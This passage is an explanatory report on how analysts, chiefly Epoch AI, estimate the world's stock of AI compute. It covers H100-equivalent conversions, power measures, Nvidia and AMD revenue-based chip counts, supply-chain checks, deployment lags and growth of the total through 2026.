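# The World's AI Compute: How Much There Is, Who Owns It and Where It Is

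## What AI compute is and how it is counted

AI compute is the computing capacity of AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Developers use it for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users or for research. The world's stock of chips limits how many large models developers can build and how many people can use them at once. No official census of that stock exists, so analysts estimate it from company revenue, customs records, power disclosures, satellite images and leaks. Most of the detailed figures for 2026 come from one research institute, Epoch AI, which publishes databases such as *AI Chip Sales*. Many of its estimates include a 90% interval, a range that Epoch AI thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For chip sales, the interval typically runs from about two-thirds of the central estimate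 to about 1.5 times it.

### From the chip to the data center

Training and inference consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs huge numbers of them at once. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such operation, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can perform each second. AI compute is a rate, like horsepower. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days can do as much work as one that runs 100,000 of the same chips for 10 days, but the second company has ten times the compute.

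A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI models work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

In the AI industry, a chip is a package of several parts. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, combines one logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) with five stacks of fast memory, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Server makers mount chips in groups, typically eight H100s to a server. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly goes into a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Network switches join many servers into a cluster that can work on a single model, and a data center supplies one or more clusters with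 electricity and cooling. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts one of the largest sites, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at a million of the company's own Trainium2 chips by January 2026.

Several companies help make each AI chip. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, sends a factory files describing the chip's physical layout. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It adds memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export controls are government rules, here mainly American, that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to other countries. They cut Huawei off from TSMC, so its Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain.

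Chips take different routes from the factory to the final customer. Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which then sell to the final customer. Google designs the broad architecture of its TPU chips, while its partner Broadcom does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the chips to Google.

Most AI chips go to hyperscalers, the largest data center operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Frontier developers are at the end of the supply chain and train models at or near the highest current capability. Some, like OpenAI, rent nearly all the compute they use.

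### Counting chips and H100-equivalents

The number of chips is the easiest figure to understand, but it is a poor basis for comparison because chips differ widely in computing power. In Epoch AI's sales data, an Nvidia A100 from 2020 has about 0.32 times the computing power of an H100, and a B300 from 2025 has 2.53 times. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls on China, has 0.15 times, so one B300 has as much computing power as about 17 H20s.

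Even counts of units can go wrong, because sources differ on what counts as one unit. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, each with two dies, so the same NVL72 rack can be counted as 36 superchips, 72 chips or 144 dies. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a total of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but You et al. worked out from the small print on his slide that he was counting dies. By the usual convention, which counts chips, the total was 3 million.

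Analysts get around the problem by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

**H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)**

The H100's dense 8-bit speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or about two quadrillion, operations per second. "Dense" means without sparsity, a mode that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds with sparsity, and Epoch AI halves those numbers because most real work doesn't benefit from it. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major developers now use it widely for both training and inference. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

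For export controls, the US government measures chips by total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Using operations per second alone rarely changes a comparison, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the bit length halves.

An invented fleet of 500,000 chips shows the conversion at work. The ratios and the rated watts per chip are Epoch AI's.

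| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Rated watts per chip | Total rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 100,000 | 2.53 | 253,000 | 1,200 | 120 MW |
| Google TPU v7 | 100,000 | 2.33 | 233,000 | 960 | 96 MW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 200,000 | 0.67 | 134,000 | 500 | 100 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 100,000 | 0.77 | 77,000 | 700 | 70 MW |
| Whole fleet | 500,000 | 1.39 (average) | 697,000 | 772 (average) | 386 MW |

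The Trainium2 chips make up 40% of the fleet by number and 19% by computing power. Two companies can each truthfully claim to have the larger fleet if they use different measures. If one had 300,000 Trainium2 chips and the other had 100,000 B200s, the first would have three times as many chips, and they would need a quarter more power (150 MW against 120 MW), but it would have about a fifth less compute (201,000 H100e against 253,000).

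The ratios are less reliable than their decimal places imply. You et al. found no published 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, so they assumed it was about double the 16-bit speed, as it is for many chips. They also gave every B200 the rating of the chip inside a GB200 system, which is 10% higher than that of a standalone B200. Neither choice is unreasonable, but small differences between fleets of chips from different makers don't mean much.

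### Power: which megawatts?

Power is a useful third unit because it appears in building permits and company announcements that don't mention chips. But people quote at least four different quantities in megawatts.

The smallest is the rated power of the chips alone. A chip's thermal design power is roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for an H100 and 1,200 for a B200. Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications and reference design for GB200 systems to estimate how much power the other equipment adds. Including the rest of the server multiplies the chips' power by 1.53, and including network switches and management computers multiplies the result by 1.14. That gives the IT power capacity, the electric power available to the computers in a data center. Including cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiplies it again, by about 1.4 at peak.

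The product of the three factors is 2.44, so a 1,200-watt B200 needs about 2,100 watts of IT power and 2,900 watts of facility power. Hyperscalers' buildings use less overhead power, so Epoch AI assumes a final factor of 1.2 for them. This lowers the product to about 2.1, which is the basis for Epoch AI's general rule that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. These are design values for one family of Nvidia systems, and real sites will differ, especially in cooling.

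Using the same factors, the invented fleet above has 386 MW of rated chip power, about 670 MW of IT power and between 810 and 940 MW of facility power. Mistaking facility power for chip power would more than double the estimated size of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates that a site's actual electricity use averages 60–80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

Power capacity is also a poor measure of computing power unless the chip type is known. OpenAI's power capacity, for example, roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's H100-equivalents quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The difference between chips can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data center in Inner Mongolia, lists 170 MW of IT power in August 2026 but only 81,000 H100e.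 At the overheads above, B200s using the same 170 MW would provide about 205,000 H100e.

### Peak speed and useful work

H100-equivalents compare chips by their theoretical peak speed, which no real workload reaches. Utilization is the share of peak operations that a workload achieves. For example, a training run that gets 800 trillion useful operations per second out of each H100, at 8-bit precision, has a utilization of about 40%.

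Memory is one reason for the shortfall. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to fetch large parts of the model from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100, and Epoch AI counts each as exactly 1 H100e. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from a chip research firm, lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 against 80 for the H100, and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35. The H200 is therefore better for inference, but the standard unit doesn't reflect this because it counts only operations.

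Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The biggest models don't fit on one chip, so several chips have to exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide for customers, warns that a chip with high advertised FLOPS can still run into limits elsewhere in the system, such as memory bandwidth.

Software also affects how much work a chip can do, but a count in H100e doesn't include it. The Decoder, a news site, reported on a round of the MLPerf inference benchmark in which software improvements alone doubled the throughput of the same Nvidia hardware. Poor software can have the opposite effect, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip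 Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who concluded that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 77% on paper. If the researchers are right, the 100,000 Ascends in the table do the work of 60,000 H100s.

Measured benchmarks would in principle compare chips better than peak operations do. SemiAnalysis runs one continuously, and *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presents its second version. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, adds memory and communication to the comparison. But benchmark results depend on the model, the software and the speed each user demands, so no single ratio converts one chip into another. Peak operations remain the common measure mostly because every chip has a specification that analysts can look up or guess.

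### Sold, running, owned, used

A chip can be recorded as sold weeks or months before it is first used in a data center, a delay called the deployment lag. Sellers such as Nvidia book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a server assembler. The server then has to reach its owner, who has to install it and switch it on. Counts based on sales are therefore higher than counts based on working data centers, and even a short lag makes a noticeable difference when sales are growing fast.

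The stock of AI compute is all the capacity accumulated so far, while additions are the capacity sold in one quarter or year. Epoch AI's current method covers six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company. It leaves out small designers and gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI calculates the stock by summing additions since 2022 or later, depending on the designer. It does not subtract chips that have broken or been retired, arguing that old chips are a small part of such a fast-growing total.

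Epoch AI defines ownership informally. A chip belongs to the company that controls it, even if outside investors hold part of the legal title, and a rented chip belongs to the cloud company. The compute at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, therefore counts as Oracle's, although OpenAI uses it. Accessible compute is a separate measure that includes what a developer owns, rents or receives from a parent company. Google DeepMind, for instance, has access to only part of Google's chips, because the rest serve Google's other products and its cloud customers.

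A chip may be in a different country from the company that owns or rents it. American hyperscalers build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips outside China. In Epoch AI's ownership figures, "China" means companies based in mainland China, whether private or state-owned.

Measuring AI compute involves four questions, each with its own evidence. Estimates of the total rely mainly on chip sellers' revenue and prices. Estimates of who owns it depend on what sellers and buyers disclose about large purchases. The best evidence of who uses it comes from developers' statements about electrical power and their contracts with cloud companies, though many of those contracts are secret. Its location has to be inferred from customs records, permits and satellite images.

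## Nvidia: from reported revenue to a count of chips

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60%, so the accuracy of the world total depends heavily on the Nvidia count. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but almost never says how many chips it has sold.

Epoch AI gets from dollars to chips in five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter.
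2. Subtract networking equipment.
3. Divide the rest among chip models.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average selling price.
5. Convert the chips to H100e.

The revenue comes from published accounts. The product mix (each model's share of sales) and the prices come from executives' remarks, press reports and judgment, and they account for most of the error.

### One quarter, step by step

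The quarter that ended on October 26, 2025 is a good example because Nvidia published most of the necessary figures. NVIDIA (2025) reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion, which includes its mainstream AI chips and the cables and switches that connect them. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* splits this into $43.03 billion for compute and $8.19 billion for networking.

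Nvidia's compute revenue includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of the total, and a 97% share leaves $41.7 billion in hardware revenue.

Most of this money came from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, whose two main versions were the B200 and the later B300. Epoch AI inferred from Nvidia's comments that the B300 had reached two-thirds of Blackwell sales. Some customers were still buying Hoppers, the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This example assumes that Hoppers brought in 5% of the hardware revenue. The price ranges in the table are Epoch AI's. Each middle price is the geometric mean, the square root of the low price times the high one.

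| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $2.1 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 355,000 | 898,000 |
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 612,000 | 1,548,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | $39,800 (average) | 1,049,000 | 2,528,000 |

So Nvidia sold roughly 1.05 million chips in three months, with the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s. The B300 accounts for 61% of that power. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which reports that the B300 had come to make up most of the compute Nvidia sells.

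Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI divides the chips between calendar quarters by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Of the 91 days in this fiscal quarter, 65 fell before October, so about 750,000 of the chips would go into the third calendar quarter and 300,000 into the fourth. When sales are rising, this method assigns slightly too many chips to the earlier quarter.

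### Where the prices and the mix come from

Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for its AI chips. Epoch AI thinks the last flagship AI product with an official list price may have been a server with eight A100s, which cost $199,000 in 2020. For later chips, Epoch has to rely on reports that often disagree. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000–40,000, but six months later SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000–23,000.

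Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a chip's price with its share of a server's price. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that eight H100s cost $195,000 and that the complete server cost about 38% more. Nvidia collects the difference only on the servers it sells itself, which one 2023 article put at about a fifth of its data center revenue. Other companies assemble most of the remaining servers.

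The same problem is worse with Blackwell, because most of these chips go into 72-chip racks. SemiAnalysis priced a rack of B200s at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, and HSBC priced one at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Both prices include parts that other companies may supply, as well as networking equipment, which was already subtracted in the second step. Epoch AI therefore settled on $33,000–42,000 per chip, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. For the B300 it added 10–20%, mainly because the chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

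A B200's price is hard to infer from its production cost, because a small change in the assumed gross margin changes the result a lot. Epoch AI estimates that the chip costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of about $26,000 if Nvidia's gross margin on it is 75% and $32,000 if it is 80%.

Any error in the estimated price affects the chip count. If the true average price were 10% lower than the estimate, the same revenue would correspond to 11% more chips and 11% more H100e.

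An error in the mix can move the chip count and the compute in opposite directions. If Hoppers had brought in 15% of revenue in the worked example instead of 5%, the count would rise by 6%, to 1.11 million chips, but the compute would fall by 4%, to 2.44 million H100e. A Hopper costs less than a B300, so a given sum buys more of them, but each H100e of compute costs $25,600 when bought as a Hopper and only about $17,000 when bought as a B300. Errors within the Blackwell generation matter less. Splitting its revenue equally between the B200 and B300 would change both totals by only about 2%.

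Nvidia's remarks on the mix are often specific. It reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025 and said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. The estimate became harder in 2026 because Nvidia now divides data center revenue by type of customer, which helps show who buys the chips but not how many there are. NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) still gave the old split for the quarter to April, with $60 billion for compute and $15 billion for networking. Networking had grown from 16% of data center revenue to 20% in half a year. The press release for the following quarter, from NVIDIA (2026), gives $89.0 billion for data centers without separating compute from networking.

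Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Assuming a networking share of 16% instead of 20% would add $4.3 billion to compute revenue, or about 100,000 chips at the B300's middle price. The product mix is also changing. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, generated $20 billion in its first big quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and analysts need a new price estimate for it. Nvidia has also started full production of a separate inference accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* puts expected demand for such products at several hundred thousand units in 2026. Dividing all compute revenue by the price of a Rubin or a B300 will miscount these accelerators.

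### Why the intervals are so wide

Multiplying middle values gives a single estimate without showing how wrong it might be. Epoch AI gets its intervals by Monte Carlo sampling, running the same calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. One run might use prices of $35,000 for the B200 and $46,000 for the B300, and 7% for Hopper's share. Each run produces a chip count. The median of these counts is the central estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. For its related model of chip components, Epoch AI uses 10,000 runs.

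Uncertainty about prices explains only part of why most of the intervals span about a factor of two, at least for recent Nvidia chips. Setting every price in the table to its low end gives 1.19 million chips, and setting them all to the high end gives 0.92 million, a factor of only 1.3. The range for a single model in a single quarter is wider, partly because the model's share of revenue is also uncertain. For A100s in early 2022, You and colleagues give a median of 148,000 chips and an interval of 113,000 to 191,000, a factor of 1.7.

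Independent errors add up more slowly than one might expect. If two inputs each span a factor of 1.6, multiplying the extremes gives a factor of about 2.6. But both inputs are seldom at their worst in the same direction, so the 90% interval of the result spans a factor of about 1.9. (This assumes log-normal inputs, for which doubling and halving are equally likely errors. Epoch AI adopted this shape for AMD and Google in January 2026, having already used it for Nvidia.)

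The sampling can't reveal a bad assumption, because it only explores the ranges people have chosen. Epoch AI's early range for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2–3 million chips. After a disclosure by Amazon, it cut its central estimate from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, below the bottom of that range. Its Nvidia estimates rest on more direct evidence, but a narrow interval still deserves some suspicion.

### What Nvidia has disclosed

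The best check on Epoch AI's model came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late 2025, he gave figures showing that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang counts dies rather than chips, and the Blackwell figure corrects for that. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips, so the model's 6.84 million is close to the 7 million disclosed. They cancel less well in computing power, because each Blackwell counts as 2.53 Hoppers. The model's total is 10.7 million H100e, about 7% below the 11.6 million calculated from Huang's figures.

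The agreement on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks. While revising its code in January 2026, Epoch AI found that a bug had made the model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had started. Adjusting the model to match the disclosure was a reasonable use of good evidence, but it means the match doesn't independently confirm the model.

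Huang's revenue figure for Hopper doesn't quite match Epoch AI's either. He gave $100 billion for the 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's allocation assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at his average price, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Rounding, server parts, software, or cheaper chips that the model counts as Hoppers could explain some of the difference.

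Blackwell is the more useful test, and the model's estimate for it was 15% low. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, since the chief executive of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. The model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or its Blackwell prices may have been too high. At the middle prices above, its 2.54 million Blackwells represent about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. At an average of $33,000, the same revenue would mean 3 million chips. Epoch AI, which left the gap unresolved, notes that standalone B200s and B300s are slightly cheaper than the rack versions it used for its prices, although the rack versions seem to dominate sales.

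### Counting from the factory side

The supply chain provides another way to check estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs: the wafers, or thin disks of silicon, on which TSMC makes the logic dies; the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM); and TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, which joins dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. If Nvidia and its rivals sold as many chips as the revenue model implies, they must have had enough of all three.

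Epoch AI turns its chip counts into component needs using the size of each part and the yield, the share that comes out usable. For packaging, the formula is:

**CoWoS wafers = number of chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)**

The wafer calculation works the same way, with an extra factor for faulty dies. For memory, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes in each and the price per gigabyte, then adds an allowance for memory lost in failed packages. Factories use these components roughly eight to ten weeks before Nvidia sells the finished chip, so Epoch AI counts them that much earlier.

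The supply figures are estimates too. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's published revenue from each generation of wafers by an assumed price of around $17,500–20,000 per wafer. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025. For memory, it estimates total HBM revenue by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share, and checks the result against annual market estimates of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

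By this calculation, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of packaging capacity and 90% of HBM in 2025, but only 10% of advanced logic wafers. The wafer figure is almost useless as a check on the chip count, because the count could be several times higher without exhausting the supply. Packaging and memory are much stricter checks. If the four companies had made over 15% more chips of the same kinds, they would have needed more packaging than TSMC could provide. For memory, the limit is about 11%. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, another version of this calculation, puts packaging use above 90%, which leaves even less room for a higher count.

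These limits show that the count can't be far too low, but they are weaker evidence that it isn't too high. Fewer chips would leave more components for other buyers or in storage. But a large unexplained surplus would be strange, because TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025, and two memory suppliers had sold out for the year.

Epoch AI also checked its cost model against Nvidia's unsold H20 chips. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory after the US government restricted H20 exports in April 2025. Accountants value unsold chips at what they cost to make, so Epoch AI divided this sum by its estimate of the H20's production cost. The result was 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. This supports the cost model, but not the selling prices that the main count depends on.

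Unsold chips can also make production differ from sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Making them had already used wafers, packaging and memory, but they weren't yet part of any customer's compute. Nvidia's total inventory then grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, though not all of that is finished chips.

### AMD's missing revenue line

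For AMD, even the starting revenue has to be estimated, because its Instinct AI chips share a reporting segment with its EPYC server processors and the company doesn't regularly say how much each brings in. AMD did say that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly revenue from its MI300 chips first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. To fill in the other quarters, You and colleagues assumed that revenue rose from about $0.7 billion in the first quarter to $1.8 billion in the last.

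The second quarter of 2025 shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. AMD reported $3.24 billion of data center revenue, but US export controls had blocked sales of a chip for China and demand for its new MI325X was weak. The estimated Instinct share of that revenue was therefore only 25–40%, or $0.8–1.3 billion. If every chip sold had been an MI300X at $10,000–15,000, the count could be anywhere from 53,000 to 130,000.

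AMD was selling several models at once. The price of the MI325X alone ranges from $10,000 to $20,000. The MI350, which came out in June 2025 and soon brought in most of the revenue, costs $22,000 to $25,000. A billion dollars of revenue means 67,000 chips at $15,000 each but only 40,000 at $25,000, so the estimated chip count depends heavily on when sales shifted from one model to the other.

You et al. worked out a price of $6,000–7,500 for the MI300A from the cost of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that contains about 44,500 of them. Cloud companies may not pay the same price as a government, however, and Citi put Microsoft's price for the related MI300X at about $10,000.

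Even if the AMD count were wrong by half, the world total would hardly change, because AMD's AI chip sales are small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates AMD's AI chip revenue at $7.2 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's compute revenue was $111 billion in just the nine months to October.

### Other analysts' numbers

Other analysts' public figures mostly cover only parts of the total. One of the few that covers a whole Nvidia product is for the H20. Reuters reported that analysts put 2024 sales at about 1 million chips, worth over $12 billion. Epoch AI's inputs imply 1.09 million chips, which is 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion compute revenue in the year to January 2025, divided by a price of $12,200 per chip. But Epoch AI used the same kind of press reports to set that price, so the two figures aren't fully independent.

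This is a wider problem with comparisons. SemiAnalysis' chip and rack prices are inputs to Epoch AI's model, and agreement with them proves little. Component estimates are a better test. Epoch AI has compared its own with figures from SemiAnalysis, the bank JP Morgan and TrendForce, a market research firm:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
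| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, first quarter of 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 (SemiAnalysis) |

The Nvidia figures closely match JP Morgan's. AMD's memory share is further off, as expected from its accounts. It's hard to know how much weight to give these comparisons, because JP Morgan hasn't published its method and analysts may draw on the same industry sources.

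Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, but the public figure doesn't separate older chips from the much faster Trainium2, so it is difficult to convert to H100e.

Forecasts of product mix can give shares of chips, which should not be read as shares of revenue. The forecast in I-Connect007, for instance, is that Hopper will make up 7% of Nvidia's high-end chip shipments in 2026. In the worked example, Hoppers brought in 5% of revenue but made up 8% of the chips.

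### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI's count omits chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, among others. For Nvidia, the count starts in 2022, although the A100 had been shipping since June 2020. The missing early sales are probably small by today's standards, since Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, about a ninth of what it was two years later.

The count also omits some data center chips. Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a cheaper Nvidia chip, to zero, so its model treats L40 revenue as revenue from other chips. One analyst forecast $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, when Nvidia's compute revenue was about $39 billion.

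The count also excludes Nvidia's chips for cars and its gaming cards, which some AI developers use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment* reports revenue of $6.4 billion in the quarter to April 2026 from edge computing, a category that combines gaming with workstations, robots and cars. Data center revenue was almost twelve times as large.

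## The world total: how large it is and how fast it grows

By mid-2026, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 33 million H100s, or about 6.5 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second at peak speed. Epoch AI's January 2026 table of quarterly sales adds up to 12.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that compute capacity grew 2.6× over the next year, which brings the total to about 33 million.

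### From 15 million to 33 million

Epoch AI published two lower totals in 2026, both for late 2025. Its January 8 data release put the total at over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at about 20 million. Much of the increase came from filling in the fourth quarter, most of which was missing in January because the latest accounts from Nvidia and Broadcom ended in October and early November. Neither total includes chips sold between January and May.

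| Date | Sold to date (million H100e) | Sold in the previous 12 months | Growth of the stock in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 | | |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 5.6× |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.4× |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 13 | 2.9× |
| Mid-2026 | 33 | 20 | 2.6× |

The growth rates for 2023 and 2024 are too high because the count starts from zero in 2022, when the world already had some AI chips, and includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024.

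The mid-2026 total could easily be off by a few million H100e. The January table predates Epoch AI's cut to its Trainium2 estimate, and lowering every quarter's figure in proportion would reduce the total to 32 million. The total would instead be 35 million if sales over the next year were 2.5 times the 9 million H100e sold in the year to mid-2025, in line with Epoch AI's trend for additions. Nvidia's prices matter more than either adjustment. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, so if their true prices were 10% below Epoch AI's estimates, the world would have about 7% more compute.

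If the stock kept growing at 2.6× a year after June, it would have reached about 50 million H100e by early December 2026, but the sales data for those months are incomplete.

The January release also gave a power figure of over 10 gigawatts, which The Decoder described as roughly twice what New York City consumes. This appears to be the rated power of the chips alone, because the chips' ratings in Epoch AI's table add up to about 11 gigawatts through September 2025. The data centers housing those chips would need about twice as much. By July 2026, AI compute was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

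### Sold but not yet running

Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not a data center has switched them on. To estimate how many are running, it assumes a deployment lag and looks up how many chips had been sold that much earlier:

**Compute running today = compute sold up to today minus the lag**

If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, only those sold by the end of September were running at the end of 2025, or about 16 million H100e. If the lag is two quarters, only those sold by the end of June were running, or about 12 million. The same method works for mid-2026, with the March total interpolated between the December and June totals.

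| Date | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 16 million | 12 million |
| Mid-2026 | 33 million H100e | 26 million | 20 million |

Even if no chip waited more than six months to be put into use, 40% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 could still have been idle at that point. A three-month error in the lag between sale and use changes the total compute in operation by about as much as all the known uncertainty about Nvidia's prices.

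Evidence on the real lag is thin. The neocloud CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first revenue from it. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave had cut this to "within weeks" by late 2025. But both figures count from delivery to CoreWeave, so they leave out the time that server makers take to build and ship the machines. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter as its reference case, which seems reasonable but is informed by only one company.

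A constant lag lowers the amount of compute running without changing its long-run growth rate much, but a lengthening lag slows growth. With a one-quarter lag throughout, running compute would have grown about 2.7×, from 9.6 million H100e in mid-2025 to 26 million a year later. If the lag had doubled to two quarters over that year, running compute would have grown only 2.1×, to 20 million H100e.

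A shortage of electricity is the most plausible reason for the lag to lengthen. Chip designers sold about 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026. If all of that compute had been Nvidia B300s, rated at 1,400 watts each, the chips would need about 7 GW and their data centers about 14 GW. With Google's more efficient TPU v7s, the data centers would still need around 11 GW. Utilities and data center builders had roughly half a year to provide that power. The International Energy Agency thinks electricity production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026).

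The number of chips waiting in warehouses is unknown. Zitron (2026) asked where the missing chips are in a September essay, *Where're All The AI Chips?* The question is fair, because researchers using satellite images and permits have found only some of the data centers. That month, Epoch AI's data center database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The other 56% could be in smaller data centers, in large ones that nobody has identified, or in warehouses.

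The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so chips weren't sitting idle for lack of customers. They could still have been idle for lack of power, since a shortage of powered chips would also raise rental prices.

### Why retirements hardly matter yet

The world total still includes retired chips. How long AI chips last is disputed, but the answer makes little difference to the total so far. Designers sold about 3.2 million AI chips in 2022 and 2023, with a combined computing power of only 1.6 million H100e. Removing them all would lower the mid-2026 total by 5%.

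Newer chips also fail. If, for illustration, 5% of chips of every age broke down each year, the total would again be about 5% too high, because the average chip, weighted by computing power, is only about a year old. The deployment lag is a much bigger correction.

A count that ignores retired chips is reasonable only because the stock is growing fast. When a stock grows steadily at 2.6× a year, chips more than five years old account for less than 1% of its compute. At 1.5× a year, they would account for 13%, and the count would be misleading.

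### Why the published growth rates differ

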